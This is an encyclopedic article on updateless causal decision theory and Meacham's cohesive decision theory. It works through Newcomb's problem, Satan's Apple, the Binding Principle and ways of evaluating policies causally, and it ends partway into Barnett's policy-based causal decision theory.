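# Updateless causal decision theory and cohesive decision theory

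## Newcomb's problem, causal choice and policies

Updateless causal decision theory is a family of theories about which act an agent ought to choose, given her beliefs and values. Decision theorists have long disagreed about which link between act and outcome should count in that choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that the agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, given what she now believes. Updateless theories also judge options by their expected causal effects, but they rank policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every situation she might face, and they use probabilities that leave out some or all of what she has observed. The main published example is cohesive decision theory, which Meacham (2010) set out in *Binding and Its Consequences* and which has a causal and an evidential version. Barnett developed a closely related theory, policy-based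 causal decision theory, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*.

### Two boxes

The dispute goes back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, putting the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and leaving the box empty otherwise. The predictor correctly predicts the choices of 99% of people who take one box and 99% of those who take both. The agent knows all of this. Dollars stand in for utility, the measure of how much she values an outcome.

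| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she treats her choice as evidence about the forecast. If she takes one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, and she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If she takes both, it is 99% likely to be empty, and she can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Barnett points out that, with these sums, taking one box has the higher expected payoff by this calculation whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

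Now suppose she considers only what her choice can cause. The predictor has already acted, so the money is either in the opaque box or not. Let *p* be her credence (her degree of belief) that it is there. One box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Whatever *p* is, the second figure is $1,000 higher. This is a dominance argument, because two-boxing does better in each column of the table and she doesn't need to know which column she is in. A more accurate predictor doesn't change the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the causal theorist can insist that even with an infallible predictor, the one-boxer would have done better by taking both.

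Nobody disputes that one-boxers tend to end up richer than two-boxers. Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that being paid for an irrational act does not make it rational. Meacham finds this reply consistent but weak, since someone who thinks one-boxing is rational will deny that the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

### One formula and the ways to fill it in

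It helps to write the two calculations as one. Meacham gives the expected utility of an act *a* as a sum over possible worlds, where a world is a complete way things might be:

EU(*a*) = Σ_w cr(*w* : *a*) · u(*w*)

Here u(*w*) is the utility of world *w*, and cr(*w* : *a*) is a placeholder for "the probability of *w* given the act *a*". The colon is not yet defined, and each way of defining it yields a decision theory.

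Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each world *w* by its ordinary conditional probability given the act *a*. This is the credence in *w* and *a* together, divided by the credence in *a*. The agent discards every world in which she does not perform the act and scales up her credences in the rest until they sum to one. EDT therefore favours the act that is the strongest evidence of a good outcome, and in its standard form it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Some philosophers, including Ellery Eells, have argued that a properly reflective evidential agent would take both boxes. If an agent is certain that she will not perform an act, her credence in it is zero, so the formula divides by zero and leaves the act's value undefined.

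CDT can fill the slot by imaging. Imaging again puts all the agent's probability on worlds where she performs the act, but it does so by moving the probability of each world where she does something else to the nearest world, or worlds, where she performs the act. "Nearest" means most similar in the respects that matter, which for a causal theorist include everything the act does not affect. The idea comes from Robert Stalnaker's account of conditionals such as "if she were to do this, that would happen". Stalnaker proposed using the probabilities of such conditionals to settle Newcomb's problem in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978.

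A small calculation shows the difference. Say the agent begins undecided, with credence one half that she will take one box.

| World | Credence at the start | Conditional on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on one-boxing discards the 0.495 in the bottom row. Imaging moves it up to "one box, empty", because the box has the same contents in the nearest world where she takes only that box. With imaging, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she had started out nearly sure of taking both boxes, the figures would have been close to $10,000 and $11,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever her starting credences.

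The other common way to formulate CDT is by intervention, a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal models. The agent draws a graph with a node for each relevant variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from her disposition to her act and to the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of the box, and from the act and the contents to the outcome. To evaluate an act, she sets the act node to that value, cuts the arrow coming into it, and recomputes only what lies downstream. The contents of the box are not downstream of the act, so their probability does not change and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. Barnett, following James Joyce and Pearl, holds that the prominent versions of CDT give the same values given a correct description of the causal situation, and chooses Pearl's for its clarity. In *Conditioning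 and Intervening*, Glymour and Meek describe the quarrel between the camps as being about whether the agent should condition on an event or on an action that brings the event about, and they think much of the argument is misplaced.

Some cases without a predictor make the causal reading attractive. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learned that she had picked up the $1, we would guess that she had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But that is no reason for her to pick it up, because if she took the $1 instead of the $100, she would just be poorer.

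The same two authors, however, deny that dominance gives independent support to two-boxing. To say that taking both boxes is better "whatever the predictor did" is to vary the act while holding the prediction fixed, and CDT already imagines alternatives by holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. A different way of imagining alternatives gives a different dominance principle. This seems right, so the payoff table alone cannot settle whether to take both boxes. But it does not remove the thought that made the argument persuasive, which is that the money is already either in the box or missing from it.

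### From acts to policies

Many causal theorists concede that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before facing Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing itself remains irrational when the time comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this position. The disposition can cause the predictor to forecast one-boxing, but the act comes too late to do so. A way of choosing can therefore be rational by the standard of good causal effects even though the act it produces is irrational by the same standard.

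A policy is a way of choosing, defined exactly as a function from the situations an agent might face to the act she takes in each. Writers differ over what counts as a situation. The entry on updateless decision theories on the discussion forum LessWrong, which credits Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov with inventing them, uses sense inputs. Barnett uses whole decision problems, whose descriptions include the agent's observations. Comparing policies also requires a prior, which is the probability function the agent uses to evaluate them before she takes in some or all of her evidence.

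An agent looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to carry an umbrella. Her prior probability is 0.4 for a cloudy sky and 0.6 for a clear one. Rain follows half of cloudy mornings and a tenth of clear ones. Carrying the umbrella lowers her utility by 2 units, and getting wet lowers it by 10. With two possible observations and two acts, she has four policies.

| On a cloudy morning | On a clear morning | Value from the prior |
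|---|---|---|
| Carry | Carry | −2.0 |
| Carry | Leave | −1.4 |
| Leave | Carry | −3.2 |
| Leave | Leave | −2.6 |

The best policy is to carry the umbrella under cloud and leave it at home under a clear sky. She would have reached the same result without any policy, by updating on what she sees each morning. On a cloudy morning, carrying the umbrella (−2) beats leaving it (−5), and on a clear one, leaving it (−1) beats carrying it (−2).

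The agreement is no accident. The value of a policy is a weighted sum with one term for each observation:

value of policy = Σ_o P(*o*) × (expected utility, given *o*, of the act the policy assigns to *o*)

Each instruction in the policy appears in only one term of the sum, so maximizing the sum means maximizing each term separately. This is what someone does when she waits, looks and then chooses, since the weights P(*o*) don't change which act is best within a term.

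Suppose the agent also has a neighbour who likes to borrow the umbrella when it is cloudy and who knows her habits perfectly. On clear mornings he brings her a present worth 6 units, but only if she would leave the umbrella behind on a cloudy one. Suppose too that her policy is in place before he forms his view of her. The two policies that leave the umbrella at home under cloud each gain 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, and "always leave it" rises to 1.0, the best of the four. If the morning is in fact cloudy, no present is coming today whatever she does. An agent who updates on the sky and then compares acts will therefore carry the umbrella, since carrying it is worth −2 and leaving it is worth −5. But the policy that looked best from the prior has her leave it and risk the rain.

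The two methods no longer agree because her payoff on clear mornings depends on what she would do on cloudy ones, so the instruction for cloudy mornings also affects the term for clear mornings. In general, choosing a policy and choosing act by act can give different results when the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another. A similar distinction on LessWrong separates problems in which the payoff depends only on behaviour given the inputs the agent actually received from problems in which it may depend on behaviour given any input.

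In a causal theory, evaluating policies can also give different results from evaluating acts when the agent observes nothing, because a policy may have effects that the act does not. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing. But if her policy already existed when the predictor made the prediction, and the predictor could read it, then her policy, unlike her act, helped determine whether the box was filled.

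### Functional decision theory and the four combinations

Functional decision theory (FDT), as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, recommends one-boxing. The agent treats her decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome, given that the output is the same wherever the function is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who imagines one showing a different sum should imagine the other showing it too. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. The agent therefore intervenes on a node for the function's output instead of the node for her physical act, so the act and the prediction change together. One-boxing then has a value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives the same values, but FDT ignores merely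 statistical correlations, such as both calculators happening to be pink. Unlike in CDT, the agent does not condition on what she observes, but instead intervenes on the node for her function's output on that input. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) states the theory more briefly. FDT's main difficulty is that a function has only one output on a given input, so the agent must work out what would follow from something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for drawing the graph this requires.

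All these theories agree when everything correlated with the act is correlated because the act causes it, and the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do in other situations. Otherwise, they differ in how they link acts to outcomes and in whether they rank acts or policies.

| Link between choice and outcome | Act, chosen after updating | Policy, chosen from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | CDT | Updateless CDT, including the causal version of cohesive decision theory and policy-based causal decision theory |
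| Other (evidence, or a shared decision function) | EDT | FDT in its policy form, and the evidential version of cohesive decision theory |

FDT fits its cell with a qualification, because the equation that Yudkowsky and Soares print ranks acts rather than policies, though it does not condition on observations. They prefer a version that ranks policies, but say that the choice makes no difference to the cases in their paper. The subject here is the upper right-hand cell, where policies are evaluated causally from the prior.

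## Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Cohesive decision theory came out of a debate about agents who cannot commit themselves in advance. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, described several puzzles in which an agent faces infinitely many offers, has good reason to accept each one, and does badly by accepting them all. They concluded that such an agent may be perfectly rational but lacks the power of binding, which means irrevocably committing herself to a future course of action. Meacham thought this reply was too lenient on ordinary decision theory, and he devised the cohesive rule to show that an agent can avoid such results without binding.

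### Satan's Apple

The central puzzle, to which Meacham added numbers, is about Eve in the Garden of Eden. Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered her every piece by the end of the second minute. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size: 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden, which lowers her utility by 10 units. Eve knows all of this.

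If she takes the first *n* pieces and refuses the rest, she ends up with 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so ten pieces are worth just over 0.999. If she takes every piece, she gets the whole apple but loses the Garden, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9, compared with 0 if she had refused everything.

Suppose Eve believes that her choice about one piece has no influence on her choices about the others. When Satan offers her the first piece, either she will go on to take infinitely many others or she won't. Whether she takes this piece makes no difference to whether she loses the Garden, since she loses it in the first case and keeps it in the second. Taking the piece therefore leaves her 1/2 better off in both cases. The same argument applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with −9, as she could have foreseen. CDT requires her to take each piece, and Meacham adds that EDT does too if Eve also treats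 her choices as evidentially independent of each other.

Arntzenius and colleagues distinguish this from a version in which Eve picks her whole set of pieces at once. They say Satan's argument fails in that version, and they compare her choice with dressing for a party. If one pair of trousers goes better with everything than any other pair, and there are finitely many outfits, then the best outfit includes those trousers. But with infinitely many outfits there may be no best one, and the inference fails. Eve should settle on some very large finite number of pieces. When the offers come one at a time, however, they accept the unwelcome result that an Eve who cannot bind herself, and who is sure that her present choice does not affect her later ones, is rationally required to get herself thrown out.

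Arntzenius and colleagues argue that making a plan does not help Eve. She can announce that she will take a million pieces and stop, but after the millionth she is free to reconsider, and she is still better off taking the next piece than refusing it. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite series of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and caring only about Eve's interests. No advisor can affect what the others do, so each should accept his piece. They also refuse to say that each choice is rational while the sequence as a whole is irrational, because Eve only ever faces individual choices and a norm for whole sequences would not motivate her.

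Binding herself would save Eve if the commitment were strong enough. But if each later piece carried an independent one-in-ten-million chance that she would take it despite her commitment, she would still take infinitely many with probability one. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later paper on the same case, points out that agents like Eve are open to a money pump even though her preferences have no obvious defect. A money pump is a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

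### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalizes this defence of ordinary decision theory into the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne confirmed to him that this was their position. But no one would excuse a rule on which agents who can bind themselves should maximize expected utility and all others should minimize it, even though its terrible advice goes only to agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham therefore suggests limiting the principle to rules of "the standard form", whose recommendations depend only on the agent's current credences, her current utilities and the acts available to her.

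In this debate, an agent who can bind herself has one extra act at every point of choice for each comprehensive strategy. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem, and a decision problem consists of the agent's credences, utilities and available acts. Performing the extra act takes her straight to the outcome that the strategy would have led to. Binding in this sense differs from willpower, the ability to carry out whatever one has planned. Meacham points out that willpower would not help Eve if she remained a causal decision theorist. Sticking to the plan CDT recommends would leave her where she would have ended up anyway, and if she stuck to some other plan, she would no longer be following CDT.

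The principle would affect more than Eve's case. Meacham discusses an example from Arntzenius's later work in which a bettor can back either team in each of ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win it. A causal agent ignores the prediction because it has no bearing on what her bet can cause. She backs the Yankees every time and expects to gain 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game. An evidential agent backs the Red Sox whatever she is told, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. She expects to lose $0.70 a game.

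This is awkward for evidential theorists who argue from the wealth of one-boxers, because in this case their theory makes people poorer. But given the Binding Principle, they can set the case aside, since an evidential agent who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing any predictions. Causal theorists could not give the same reply in a Newcomb problem where the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. So the principle protects CDT from Satan's Apple but weakens one of its defences against EDT.

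Meacham's case against the principle starts from an older dispute about an example called Death in Damascus. A man must go to Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow, and he will die if he chooses the city where Death has an appointment with him. Death fixed the appointment weeks ago, based on a highly reliable prediction of the man's choice. Under CDT, any sign that he will choose one city is a reason to choose the other, so none of his decisions is stable. Some causal theorists reply that the instability tends to disappear if he can perform a mixed act, such as letting a coin decide. One could then say that the instability does not count against CDT, because it affects only agents who have no mixed acts.

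Meacham finds this reply implausible. The man originally had two options, and mixed acts give him infinitely many. The reply also assumes that Death, who can predict the man, cannot predict the coin, which raises the man's chance of survival from almost nothing to 50%. What CDT recommends in this much better situation is irrelevant to what it recommends in the original one. Mixed acts would be useful to the man, but so would omniscience, and a decision rule's bad results for agents who are not omniscient still count against it.

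The argument against the Binding Principle runs parallel:

1. If a rule gives a counterintuitive result in some case, that is a mark against the rule.
2. Adding binding acts to the case produces a different decision problem, because the agent has options that she lacked before.
3. How well the rule does in that other problem has no bearing on its result in the original one.
4. The result might still be excusable if no rule whatever could avoid it without binding, since "ought" implies "can".
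5. Some rules do avoid it without binding, so the excuse is not available.

Step 4 is Meacham's concession to the other side, and he thinks it explains why the Binding Principle sounds right, since it would be unfair to blame CDT for something that no theory could prevent. Defenders of CDT can still reject step 1 by denying that anything is wrong with what Eve does, because each acceptance makes her better off given everything she cannot now change. Meacham counts the disaster only as a demerit of ordinary decision theory, to be weighed with everything else, and allows that some form of the ordinary theory may still be the most plausible one overall.

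### Ranking strategies by initial credences

Step 5 needs an actual rule, and this is where cohesive decision theory comes in. The rule has the agent do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. Let *ic* be her initial credences and *iu* her initial utilities, and let CS be the proposition that she acts in accordance with a particular comprehensive strategy. The cohesive expected utility of the strategy is

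CoEU(CS) = Σ_i ic(w_i : CS) · iu(w_i)

The agent evaluates each strategy using her initial credences and values. For each possible world, she multiplies its probability, on the supposition that she follows the strategy, by how much she initially valued it, then adds up the results. She then finds a strategy with the highest sum and performs the act it assigns to her current decision problem.

The colon is the same placeholder as in the formula for single acts. Conditionalizing the agent's initial credences on CS gives the evidential version of the theory, while imaging them on CS gives the causal version. Meacham does not say which facts about the world should stay fixed when the supposition covers everything the agent ever does, and the theory's verdicts in cases with predictors depend on which facts do.

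Satan's Apple does not raise this difficulty. Supposing that Eve follows a strategy fixes all her choices at once, so it no longer matters that accepting one piece has no influence on accepting another. Eve also knows which piece Satan is offering at each point, so she faces a different decision problem each time and a strategy can treat the pieces differently. The strategy "take everything" is worth −9, and "take the first *n*" is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

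No strategy is best, because adding one more piece to a finite number always improves the total. For such cases, Meacham allows any option that falls short of the least upper bound, here 1, by no more than some tiny margin. If the margin is one millionth, every acceptable strategy takes the first 19 pieces, because each is worth more than the margin. Acceptable strategies can differ on whether to take any later piece.

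So the rule permits Eve to stop but never requires her to, as Meacham acknowledges. If she acted on a different acceptable strategy each time, always choosing one that takes the piece in front of her, she would take them all and lose the Garden without breaking the rule. Permission to stop is enough for Meacham's argument, because the complaint against ordinary decision theory was that it *requires* the steps that lead to disaster. But the rule protects Eve less than binding would.

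There is another gap to close. The formula uses credences and utilities that the agent may no longer have, so the rule isn't of the standard form, and a defender of the Binding Principle might say that the comparison is unfair. Meacham answers with a second rule, cohesive decision theory₂, which does have the standard form:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σ_i cr(ic_i) Σ_j ic_i(w_j : CS) · u(w_j)

Here u is her current utility function, and each ic_i is a credence function that she might have started with. She calculates the strategy's value under each ic_i and averages the results, weighting each by her current credence that she started with that function. Suppose she is 70% confident that she started with ic_1 and 30% confident that she started with ic_2. Strategy S is worth 10 under ic_1 and 0 under ic_2, while strategy T is worth 4 under ic_1 and 12 under ic_2. Then S scores 7 and T scores 2.8 + 3.6 = 6.4,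 so she follows S. If she later learned that she had started with ic_2, she would switch to T. New evidence can therefore change how this rule ranks strategies, but only by changing her beliefs about which credences she started with.

The two rules also differ for people whose values change. Meacham, discussing a different point, imagines someone who at first values only the happiness of sentient beings and later values only money. After the change, the original formula still requires her to follow the strategy that is best for happiness, while cohesive decision theory₂ requires her to follow the one that makes the most money, still judged by her initial credences.

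Meacham describes cohesive decision theory as a way of coordinating what one person does at different times, and suggests that one might want the same coordination between different people. A global comprehensive strategy, GCS, pairs every possible agent with a comprehensive strategy. Its value is

GCoEU(GCS) = Σ_i cr(oup_i) Σ_j oup_i(w_j : GCS) · u(w_j)

where each oup_i is a candidate for the objective ur-prior, the one set of credences that every agent ought to have in the absence of any evidence. The agent may be unsure which candidate is correct, so she again takes a weighted average. She then performs the act that the best global strategy picks out for her. The formula uses an objective ur-prior because it would otherwise have to single out one person's initial credences to judge everyone's strategies by.

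Ranking global strategies changes the outcome in the case of the infinite series of advisors. If each advisor causally ranks only his own strategies, he holds the others' choices fixed, so accepting is always better and Eve is expelled from the Garden. A global strategy can have the first twenty advisors accept and all the rest refuse. Since every advisor wants what is best for Eve, they all rank the global strategies the same way, and the rule permits them to keep her in the Garden.

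It would help less when people's interests conflict. Suppose two strangers each gain by cheating the other, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if both are honest. The formula uses the deliberating agent's own utilities, so each stranger ranks highest a global strategy in which he cheats and the other is honest. Each then does his part in the strategy he ranks highest, so both cheat.

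### What the agent learns and where she starts

Meacham thinks his theories deserve attention apart from their role in the argument, and he explains in a footnote that they do not presuppose willpower, foresight or any earlier commitment. Eve could think about the matter for the first time at the thirtieth piece, without having made a plan, and the rule would still apply. Like CDT, it assigns acts to agents in decision problems, and Meacham holds that it demands no more of them than CDT does.

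An agent who follows the rule still uses what she has learned. Her current credences are part of the decision problem, so a strategy can give different instructions for different evidence, as the umbrella policies did. What she learns doesn't change which strategy is best by the original formula, but it determines which of the strategy's instructions she should carry out now. Some readers object that an agent should go by her present credences instead of her initial ones, but Meacham thinks this objection is hard to state without begging the question.

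Cohesive decision theory needs an account of the agent's initial credences, and Meacham considers three candidates. The first is the credences she actually had when she began to have beliefs. He finds this uncomfortable, because there seems to be no reason to give her first credences more authority than her last. He prefers something like an ur-prior, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think that there is one ur-prior for everybody. Subjective Bayesians allow different agents to have different ones, so on their view the cohesive rule could prescribe different acts for two people with the same evidence and values. The third candidate, which Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him, is the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Cohesive decision theory would then be a kind of ideal observer theory, on which prudence means acting as such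 a subject would have wanted from the start.

The choice between these can change what the theory recommends. Meacham mentions a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's initial credences already encode what is in the boxes. An evidential agent with those credences would never have wanted to bind herself to one-boxing, because she never expected it to make her rich. If *ic* stands for her literal first credences, the evidential version of the cohesive theory recommends taking both boxes. If *ic* is instead an ur-prior, which leaves out that information and all her other evidence, the theory can recommend one-boxing. The drawback is that an ur-prior need not be a state of mind the agent was ever in, so the idea that she is doing what she would once have bound herself to do becomes less literal.

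### Plans, resolve and earlier commitments

Meacham says that Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen had proposed similar rules. Their theories differ from his mainly in giving weight to something the agent has actually done, such as forming an intention or adopting a plan.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues that it is rational to keep a sincere assurance even when breaking it would be better at the time, because people who reason this way can give assurances that others will believe. But he holds that this is rational only if keeping the assurance leaves the agent better off than if he had made no commitment at all. He tests this on a farmer who needs help with his harvest. Without help, the outcome is worth 5 to the farmer. If his neighbour helps and he helps in return, the outcome is worth 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and he will know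 which of these he faces before his turn to help. The neighbour will help only if the farmer is going to return the help in either case.

An unconditional assurance has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 for the farmer, compared with 5 if he gives no assurance. Gauthier nevertheless denies that the farmer could rationally honour it in the unlucky case, where he would get 0 instead of 5, so a rational farmer cannot sincerely offer it. Under cohesive decision theory, the farmer should return help even when he is unlucky, because the strategy of always returning help has an expected value of 6.4 by his initial credences, provided that the neighbour's belief depends on the farmer's strategy in the way the relevant version of the theory requires.

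Gauthier softens his view by allowing general policies, whose accumulated benefits can make up for a loss on one occasion. He still rules out any threat that would bring utter disaster on the agent if it failed, however unlikely failure was. He once held that later deliberation should defer to earlier deliberation, but gave this up because it requires the agent to persist in a course she now knows to be ruinous. Cohesive decision theory is closer to the view he abandoned, but it does not require any earlier deliberation to have taken place.

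McClennen argues against separability, which he defines in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993) as the principle that what an agent would choose partway through a plan must match what she would choose if she faced the same remaining options with no history behind them. Instead of really cooperating with her future self, an agent who accepts separability can only predict what that self will do and adjust to it, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

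McClennen's alternative is resolute choice, in which a plan adopted earlier governs what the agent chooses later. According to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 1988), the resolute agent always acts on the preferences she has at the time, but those preferences can rationally vary with the context. The chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that the plan must be defensible both when she makes it and when she carries it out. Meacham's original formula does not require the plan to be defensible when she carries it out, because it ranks strategies only by her initial credences and utilities.

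Bratman's theory, like the other two, gives Eve a stronger reason to stop than Meacham's does if she planned beforehand to take a million pieces. On Meacham's reading, all three philosophers would say she is then obliged to refuse the next piece, while his own rule would let her take it. But this obligation depends on her having made the plan, and the cohesive rule permits her to stop even if she never made one. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman also disagree with each other about Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a rich scholar will pay someone a million dollars for sincerely intending tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow morning that would make her ill for a day. She will have the money before she needs to drink anything. Gauthier holds that she should form the intention and then drink the toxin in the morning.

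## How a policy can be evaluated causally

A causal theorist can understand Meacham's supposition that the agent follows a strategy in at least three ways, and these do not all give the same advice in Newcomb's problem.

Suppose the agent comes into existence on Monday. On Wednesday the predictor examines her, forecasts with 99% accuracy whether she will take one box or both, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. She first hears about the boxes on Friday, when she has to choose.

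### Three readings of one supposition

On what could be called the accordance reading, the theorist supposes only that the agent's acts match the policy. The policies "take one box" and "take both" then differ only in what she does on Friday, which doesn't affect Wednesday's forecast. Her credence *p* that the box is full is the same under both policies, so taking both is worth $1,000 more, just as it is when the theorist ranks acts instead of policies.

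On the binding reading, the theorist supposes that the agent irrevocably commits herself on Monday. The commitment is in place by Wednesday and the predictor can detect it, so committing to one box is worth $990,000 and committing to both is worth $11,000. This requires no new idea of causation, because binding oneself is an ordinary act with ordinary effects. But the agent in the story never bound herself, so the theory has to be that she should do on Friday what she would have committed herself to on Monday if she had been able to.

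On the policy-variable reading, some lasting feature of the agent, such as her way of making decisions, causes both Wednesday's forecast and Friday's act. The theorist supposes that this feature is different and works out the effects. The values are the same as for binding, but no act on Monday is needed.

| Reading | What the supposition changes | Policy of taking one box | Policy of taking both |
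|---|---|---|---|
| Accordance | Her acts | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Binding | A commitment on Monday | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Policy variable | A common cause of her act and the forecast | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The binding and policy-variable readings agree here because the predictor treats a committed one-boxer and a natural one-boxer alike. They disagree if a cruder predictor fills the box only when he finds a signed contract in her desk on Wednesday, and she had no chance to sign one. On the binding reading, she should take only that box on Friday, although it is certainly empty, because a contract would have brought her the million. On the policy-variable reading, she should take both boxes, because the forecast doesn't depend on how she makes decisions.

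### Which reading fits Meacham's formula

The causal version of the formula images the agent's initial credences on the proposition that she acts in accordance with a strategy. On the accordance reading, the nearest world where she does so keeps everything that her acts don't cause. In Newcomb's problem, this includes the forecast, so causal cohesive decision theory recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

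But Meacham also says that the rule prescribes the acts the agent would have bound herself to. To argue that even causal agents who can bind themselves can end up poor, he uses a prediction made before the agent's birth. That timing would matter only if binding could influence a prediction made afterward, such as Wednesday's. So a causal agent who could bind herself on Monday would commit to taking one box, but the formula on the accordance reading doesn't prescribe that act.

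His definition of binding doesn't settle whether following a strategy can change the forecast, because it gives a binding act the same outcome as following the strategy. If following a strategy doesn't change the forecast, then neither does binding, and it no longer matters whether the prediction comes before or after her birth. If binding can change the forecast, then following a strategy can too, and the supposition that she follows one covers more than her acts.

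None of this weakens Meacham's argument against the Binding Principle, because that argument uses Satan's Apple, which involves no predictor. It does affect his claim that cohesive rules avoid the "why ain'cha rich?" objection, which is that one-boxers predictably end up richer. In the dated case, the causal version avoids the objection only on the binding or policy-variable reading. Meacham says that the evidential versions take one box even when both boxes are transparent, but he doesn't say this of the causal versions.

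The wording of the formula favours the accordance reading, although the purpose he gives it favours the binding one. The binding reading also needs a date on which the agent binds herself, and an ur-prior doesn't supply one because it need not be her state of mind on any particular day.

### Intervening on every act in a sequence

A theorem about sequences of choices might seem to favour the accordance reading. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, model an agent who alternates between acting and receiving a percept, meaning whatever she observes in return, over a finite lifetime. A hidden state influences both her acts and her percepts. In Newcomb's problem it is the content of the opaque box. Writing *h* for the history so far, *s* for the hidden state, *a* for the next act and *e* for the next percept, the causal agent calculates

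μ(*e* | *h*, do(*a*)) = Σ_s μ(*s* | *h*) · μ(*e* | *s*, *h*, *a*)

Here μ is her model of the environment, and do(*a*) is the intervention that sets the act to *a*. Her credence in the hidden state depends on the history but not on the act she is considering.

Everitt and colleagues then define an intervention on a whole policy as a series of interventions, one on each act the policy prescribes from now until the end of the agent's life. They prove that the next percept has the same probability under this series as under an intervention on the next act alone. This holds because intervening on her future acts gives her no information about the hidden state, and because the probabilities of the later percepts sum to one and drop out of the calculation.

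For evidential agents, by contrast, it matters whether they consider an act or a policy. In one of the paper's examples, people with a certain parasite are more likely to pet kittens, and the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent who conditions on her whole policy notices that she would refuse to pet a kitten if she met one, takes this as a sign of health, and skips the doctor. An agent who conditions only on her next act goes to the doctor. The causal agent also goes to the doctor, and she pets the kitten.

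The theorem gives the accordance reading some support by showing that a causal agent gains nothing in Newcomb's problem by thinking about policies, if intervening on a policy just means intervening on each act. But that meaning is part of the definition, so the theorem doesn't justify it. The causal graph has no variable for the policy, and whatever disposes the agent to act one way or another is part of the hidden state, which the interventions don't change. The theorem is therefore no evidence against the policy-variable reading.

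The theorem also covers only the next percept. After acting, the agent treats her act as evidence about the hidden state. She would not do this if she valued her whole plan at the start by interventions alone, so the two ways of valuing a longer plan can give different results.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a case where the agent can actually bind herself, by paying $300,000 to sign a contract that makes her pay another $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Their causal agent signs if the offer comes before the prediction and refuses if it comes after. With a 99% accurate predictor, signing early is worth about $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000, compared with $11,000 for not signing. On the policy-variable reading, she would not need the contract and could keep the $300,000.

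In this framework, the causal agent's choices depend on what the modeller puts in the hidden state. If the modeller treats all the uncertainty as randomness in the environment, leaving only one hidden state, the causal agent makes the same choices as the evidential agent who conditions on her next act, and so takes one box. Everitt and colleagues regard how to divide the uncertainty between the hidden state and the environment as an open question in general. A causal theory of policies faces a similar question about which variables belong in the graph.

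### Barnett's policy variable

Barnett answers it in an Oxford master's thesis by giving the policy a variable of its own. The agent faces a decision problem *D* with a set of available acts. Like a causal decision theorist, she has a causal graph with a node ACT for what she does and a node OUTCOME for what results. Policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT) adds a node POLICY, with an arrow from POLICY to ACT. For each available act *a*, POLICY can take the value π_D,a, which means being the kind of agent who takes *a* in problem *D*. Policy fixes act:

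Cr(ACT = *a* | POLICY = π_D,a) = 1

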